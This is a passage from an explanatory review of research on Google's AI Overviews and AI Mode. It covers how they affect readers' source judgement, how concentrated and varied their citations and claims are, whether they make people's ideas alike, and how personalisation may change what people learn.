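Melumad and Yun's third experiment avoids much of this problem because it used Google's own overviews. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) also used a realistic layout, placing an AI answer above ordinary results for some of the 37,561 readers in a trial on The Washington Post's website. But it studied where readers' attention went, and both groups searched the same collection of articles, so it can't show how people choose between reliable and unreliable publishers.

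### How much judgement did people use before?

Google's defenders can reply that most people never compared sources very carefully, and data from Agarwal and Sen supports them. When the researchers hid an overview, people still clicked on nothing in more than half of those searches. When they did click, they opened only about four pages for every three searches, almost the same as when Google showed the overview.

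People also relied heavily on Google's ranking, which left much of the judgement to Google. Hiding an overview at the top of the page led to extra clicks on the results below. Nearly half of these clicks went to the first result, and about four-fifths went to the first three. In a 2007 eye-tracking study by Bing Pan and colleagues, students also favoured results near the top of Google's list, even when the descriptions under them were less relevant.

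That person still arrives at a page with an author, a date and a context, any of which might lead them to doubt it. A reader who skips an unfamiliar site for one they know has also made a judgement, which click counts can't capture. The old results page made these judgements easy but didn't force anyone to make them.

Roberts's point about secrecy also partly supports Google, because readers of the old list couldn't see why one page ranked above another either. Gonzales conceded that ranking "was never neutral, but it was visible", meaning that people could at least see the competing results. A reader who distrusted the first link could open the second. In AI Mode, a page that the system processes but doesn't use may never appear.

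AI answers can also draw on more sources than most people would open. *Research Paper Preprint Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Price, 2025) summarises a comparison of ordinary Google search with four AI search tools from Google and OpenAI. Most of the AI tools covered a wider range of sources. A summary of six pages could be a big improvement for someone who would have read only the first result. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also found browsing patterns consistent with people individually exploring more of the web when they use language models. The study was not an experiment, though, so the pattern may arise because curious people are more likely to take up AI.

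A wider range of sources isn't necessarily a better one. Aral, Li and Zuo found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources than ordinary search did, whereas *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that Google's summaries cited more. A reader who lets the system compare sources relies on it to choose good pages and read them correctly.

### Saved effort or lost judgement?

When someone reads a summary and clicks on nothing, they may have found what they needed or given up. Germain told On Point that such searches mean people are satisfied, but researchers who study search use the term "good abandonment" only when the person leaves because they have the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a system that learns to tell successful searches from failed ones using whole search sessions that people have reviewed. Twelve randomised experiments gave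 initial evidence that its results point in the right direction. A method like this can show whether a search seemed to succeed, but not whether the person came away with a true belief.

Satisfaction surveys are also little evidence of how well people judge sources. The people who chose cars with the AI tool were happier than those who used the search engine, but they made more mistakes. Agarwal and Sen found that people rated Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, whether or not they saw overviews. People didn't seem to miss the overviews, which casts doubt on how much effort the summaries save.

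The best sign that people are merely saving effort would be that they check less when little is at stake but as much as ever when an answer matters or looks odd. To test this, researchers could give people a mix of trivial and serious questions, make some of the answers wrong, and record who notices. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that could measure part of this. It gave people a chatbot with a button that searched Google for the same question, and tracked which sources they used to check the chatbot's answers. The search used Google's Web filter so that a second AI summary wouldn't interfere.

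If AI answers weaken people's judgement, people who have used them for months should do worse than a comparison group at picking reliable sources from a plain list of links. Germain said that some research already finds frequent AI users worse at critical thinking. But this could also be because people who find critical thinking hard use AI more often. Randomly assigning people to see or not see the AI summaries would separate the two explanations. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension can do this, but their two-week experiment didn't test participants' ability to judge sources.

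## Do AI answers make what people learn more alike?

Google's AI Overviews draw on at least as wide a range of sites as its ordinary results, and their sources change more when someone repeats a question. But many people now read one summary when they might once have opened different pages. In several experiments, AI help also made people's writing or ideas more similar. Most of those experiments tested writing tools rather than search, and all of them predate the May 2026 redesign.

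### A "single machine voice"

This worry dates from the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, when Axios wrote that life online would become more convenient but duller if Google answered most questions "in a single machine voice".

After the redesign, critics again raised the concern that AI answers narrow what people learn. Thomas Germain told On Point that "AI is shrinking the world", because people get easy access to a "truncated, sometimes anemic version of it". The show's presenter, Chakrabarti, feared that a corporation's decisions about what people should know would narrow "the pipeline of information". Michigan Public (2026) reported a related complaint that a chatbot's summary comes with only a few links, while a web search returns many pages of them.

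In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that language models produced a narrower range of claims than web pages did. In a later revision, they called this "particularly alarming" given the move towards "AI-exclusive designs" in search. Their evidence for that move was a TechCrunch article by Sarah Perez, which had overstated it.

Anne-Laure Le Cunff, a neuroscientist at King's College London who once worked at Google, was more concerned about chance discoveries. In *We Are Losing the Ability to Discover What We Didn’t Know to Ask*, a July 2026 New York Times essay, she wrote that people were losing the opportunity to stumble on unexpected pages while searching.

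### What would count as "more alike"?

Critics use "alike" for several different things, which researchers measure separately.

| Kind of sameness | What researchers compare | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rely on a few sites | Citations across many questions | The share that goes to the most-cited sites |
| Different people get the same answer | Several answers to one question | The share of sources the answers have in common |
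| People end up with similar ideas | What people write or believe afterwards | How similar their texts or opinions are |

A service can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, ordinary search shows most people nearly the same list of results for a given question, but its results include thousands of sites across all questions.

Suppose Ana and Ben both ask Google about freezing rice. Ana's answer cites a food-safety agency, a recipe blog, a university and a newspaper. Ben's cites the same agency and blog, plus a supermarket and a video. The answers share two of six different sources, so their overlap is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Researchers call this measure Jaccard similarity, and it runs from 0, when two lists share nothing, to 1, when they contain the same sources. A related measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to sources near the top of each list.

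Neither measure shows whether Ana and Ben got the same advice, because their different sources might all recommend cooling the rice quickly. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) warns against treating the similarity of answers and the variety of their sources as interchangeable.

Sameness isn't always bad, since everyone who asks when a museum opened should get the same year. Variety matters more when a question has several good answers or when people reasonably disagree.

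### Do AI answers rely on fewer sites?

In spring 2026, AI Overviews spread their citations more widely than the ordinary results around them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the five most-cited sites received 20% of the overviews' citations, while the five most common sites on the same results pages received 47% of the links. More than half of the sites cited in overviews appeared only once in 40 days.

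That comparison somewhat favors the overviews. The researchers counted every link on the first page, about 32 per page, and half of those led to platforms such as YouTube and Facebook. YouTube counts as one site even though many different people make its videos. The ordinary pages also linked to about twice as many different sites in total, though with about four times as many links. Half of the searches were about sport because the researchers used trending topics.

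Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made a more even comparison, since the overviews and the ordinary results each had about nine sources on average. They ran 11,500 searches on 7 and 8 December 2025. The top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites in 53% of searches, compared with 40% for the first source in the overview. However, Google's own sites, including YouTube, appeared more often in the overviews than in the ordinary results.

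The complaint about "only a few links" therefore fits AI Overviews poorly. The many pages of ordinary results add little variety in practice, because over 97% of clicks go to the first page, according to research cited by Grossman and colleagues. But Google showed only three of an overview's sources by default, and people had to click to see the rest.

Counting citations would also miss some of the narrowing, because a site can be cited and contribute very little to the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited, using 11,000 real searches. The summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and longer pages, made much less use of the social media posts they cited, and underused sources with a negative tone.

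Other AI services vary widely in how concentrated their citations are. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 20 sites received 20.5% of all citations from the Chinese service DeepSeek and 70.8% from its rival Wenxin. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found a corresponding figure of 38% for AI Overviews, though the two studies used different questions. Concentration seems to depend a good deal on how a company builds its system, so Google could increase or reduce it.

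AI answers may make what people learn about niche subjects more alike. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) tested AI services with 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones, and found that the services tended to rely on the same small group of sources for little-known products and companies. It tested Google's Gemini model rather than AI Overviews.

### Different sites, or more of them?

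AI Overviews often use pages that don't appear in the ordinary results. In the December searches, the average overlap between the two was only 0.18. In the spring study, about 30% of the sites cited in overviews were not on the first page of results.

People who read both the overview and the links can see a wider range of sources. Those who read only the overview get a different selection, which may be no wider and could be worse. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that overviews cited 44% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results. The overviews favoured commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results more often included government health services and academic hospitals.

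The low overlap is also between individual pages rather than whole sites. Huang and colleagues found a 68% overlap between the 100 sites that AI Overviews used most and the 100 that ordinary Google results used most. So the two systems mostly rely on the same well-known sites, but often pick different pages from them for a given question.

### Do two people get the same answer?

Two people who type the same words at the same moment will probably get similar but not identical AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues ran each of 100 searches twice at the same time, on the same type of device in the same location. The overlap between the two sets of sources was 0.66 for overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. For lists of ten sources, that would mean about eight in common for overviews and nine for ordinary results.

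Small changes to a search's wording affected the results more than repeating the search did. The researchers edited 200 searches without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "what is" with "what's". For overviews, rank-biased overlap was 0.49 between the original and edited searches, compared with 0.69 when they repeated a search. For ordinary results, it was 0.74, compared with 0.86. When an overview's sources changed more, its wording usually did too.

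*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found even less consistency from one day to the next. When a search produced an overview on both days, the average overlap in sources was only 0.157, and the text was almost never identical. Much of the change probably reflects new events, since an answer about a basketball tournament should change after each round.

These results count against the simplest version of the "single voice" argument, because Google doesn't give everyone the same answer. But the variation may be an accident of how the system works rather than a range of viewpoints. If Ana's overview cites one hospital and Ben's cites another, both may well give the same advice.

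AI Overviews can also favor one side of a debate. Grossman and colleagues tested 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. A third of the overviews opened with a yes or a no. Some of these may have given the other side further down, but a hurried reader would see the yes or no first.

People who use different services or languages see fewer of the same sources. Huang and colleagues found that the 100 sites AI Overviews cited most overlapped by only 24% with those a GPT model with web search cited most. They coined the term "answer bubbles" to describe how the same question produces a different picture of the world on each service. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* found that Google's Chinese and English answers shared only about 3% of their sites. Much of this difference is unsurprising, because Chinese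 speakers want pages they can read.

### How varied are the claims?

Wright and colleagues counted claims rather than sources, because a count of sources can't show whether answers cover different facts and arguments. They gave 27 language models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from free speech to the Berlin Wall. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

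The score, Hill-Shannon diversity, is roughly a count of the different claims a model makes, with rare claims counting for less. If a model makes four different claims equally often, it scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, it scores only about 1.2, because a reader will nearly always get the same claim.

Web pages from an ordinary Google search scored 3,110 for variety on average, about 19% more than the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 2,621. But most families of models had become more varied over three years, and models that could draw on search results scored much higher than those relying on their training alone. AI Overviews also draw on search results, so the scores of models without search would be a poor guide to how varied Google's answers are.

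The comparison with ordinary search is hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues used up to 40 web pages per topic and called this a weak baseline because the web contains far more, but few people read 40 pages about a topic such as the Berlin Wall. The result applies to a large group of people who each read different pages, whereas most people click near the top of the list. The study also didn't test Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode.

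Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that when a question had many valid answers, recent models often gave answers from a small, standard set. Someone who asks what to do with leftover rice may be happy to make fried rice, but if millions of people ask, many of them will make it too.

Google reported in May that people were increasingly using AI Mode to plan and brainstorm, with searches that began "ideas for" or "where should I". These questions rarely have one right answer, so a narrow set of suggestions could leave out more good options than it would for a factual question.

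### Do people's own ideas become more alike?

Several experiments have found that AI help makes people's work more similar, though mostly when they were writing rather than searching. In a 2024 experiment that Wright and colleagues cite, Barrett Anderson and colleagues asked 36 people to come up with ideas using ChatGPT or another creativity tool. With ChatGPT, people produced more ideas in greater detail, but different people's ideas were more alike. Each person could reasonably feel that the tool had helped, because the loss of variety is visible only when ideas are compared across the group.

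In an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, people wrote argumentative essays with no AI help, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another, while those written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of variety. The similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the parts people wrote themselves were as varied as they were without AI help.

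That last result is reassuring about search, because someone who reads an AI Overview and then writes in their own words isn't pasting in the model's sentences. But in Melumad and Yun's experiments, which did involve looking things up, people who learned from AI summaries gave more similar advice.

AI text can also change opinions. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people used an AI assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. Their writing moved towards the assistant's view, and so did their answers to a later survey. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites another experiment in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies.

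A shift in opinion doesn't necessarily make people more alike. Views converge if a summary moves everyone towards the same position, but a group that had mostly agreed may become more divided if the summary gives sceptics a good argument they hadn't heard. To tell which happened, researchers would need to measure how far apart people's views were before and after reading, as well as the average change.

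### How varied was people's reading before?

Ordinary search already steered most people to the same few pages, as the clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed. An AI Overview can therefore give each person more sources than before and still make what people in a group learn more alike.

In a hypothetical example, ten people look up how long frozen rice keeps, and each opens one page. Five choose the first result, three the second and two the third. If they read an overview instead, all ten would read the same one, drawn from eight pages.

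| | One click each | The same AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Sources behind what each person reads | 1 | 8 |
| Different sources across the group | 3 | 8 |
| Average overlap between two people | 0.31 | 1 |

Variety has risen by the first two measures, but any two people now have much more in common. Even if their overviews overlapped by only 0.66, as in the repeated searches, that would still be about twice the overlap between people who each clicked a link.

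The people who clicked on links may also have disagreed afterwards, which can prompt someone to check. If the overview is right, the group that relied on it is better off for agreeing, but if it's wrong, nobody in that group has read anything else.

People see less of those sources when they read an overview than when they open the pages themselves, and the table doesn't show this difference. Someone who opens a recipe blog reads its author's whole explanation and may notice a link to something unrelated, while someone who reads an overview gets perhaps a sentence derived from the blog.

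Le Cunff bases her case for chance discoveries partly on brain research, which Daily Nous' *Philosophy, Brain Studies, and the Value of Curiosity* describes. In one study, people waiting for the answer to an intriguing question remembered unrelated information better than they otherwise would. Le Cunff argued that an instant answer ends this curiosity too soon.

A reader of Daily Nous objected that finding one thing quickly leaves more time to look for the next. That seems right for someone who wants a phone number, but less so for someone exploring a subject, who doesn't yet know what to look for next. The memory study, however, tested what people remembered while they waited, not whether they found more surprising pages through ordinary search.

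### What does personal tailoring change?

The redesign also gives people more ways to get different answers. They type longer questions into AI Mode, and *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (Silva, 2026) reports that more than one in six AI Mode searches in the United States use voice or images. A photo of the leftovers in someone's fridge is more individual than the words "leftover rice recipe". Follow-up questions can make people's answers differ further, unless most people choose the ones Google suggests.

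Personal Intelligence can personalize answers further by using a person's email and photos. Wired's *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search* reported that Robby Stein promised "entire experiences created just for you" at the May launch. Germain thought AI was shrinking the world, but said in the same broadcast that Google's results would be "infinitely personalized".

Silva, who studies information policy at the University of Pittsburgh, feared that personalized answers would leave each person in "a community of one". People used to get broadly similar results for the same search, which gave them some common ground even when they disagreed. If each answer depends on the user's personal history, others can't easily check it or argue with it.

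Both worries can be justified at once. Suppose a town is voting on a new bypass, and there are ten facts worth knowing. If Google gives everyone the same five, neighbours can discuss them, but nobody hears the other five. If it gives each person a random five, the town will probably know all ten between them. But two neighbours will have only two or three facts in common on average, and the chance that three neighbours all know a particular fact is one in eight.

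Real tailoring would reflect each reader's interests rather than vary at random. A commuter might get the journey times while a birdwatcher gets the damage to a wood, and each could come away thinking the decision was obvious. Both answers could be accurate and come from the same council report, in which case tailoring would have made the answers less alike without adding any sources.

There is little evidence that Google personalized its AI overviews before the redesign. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 100 searches from one researcher's laptop, signed in to a Google account, and compared them with automated searches. The signed-in overviews were as similar to the automated ones as two sets of automated overviews were to each other. But the test covered only one account, five months before Google opened Personal Intelligence to people without a subscription. A better test would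 compare answers for many people who have connected their email and photos, and researchers would need their permission to see the results.
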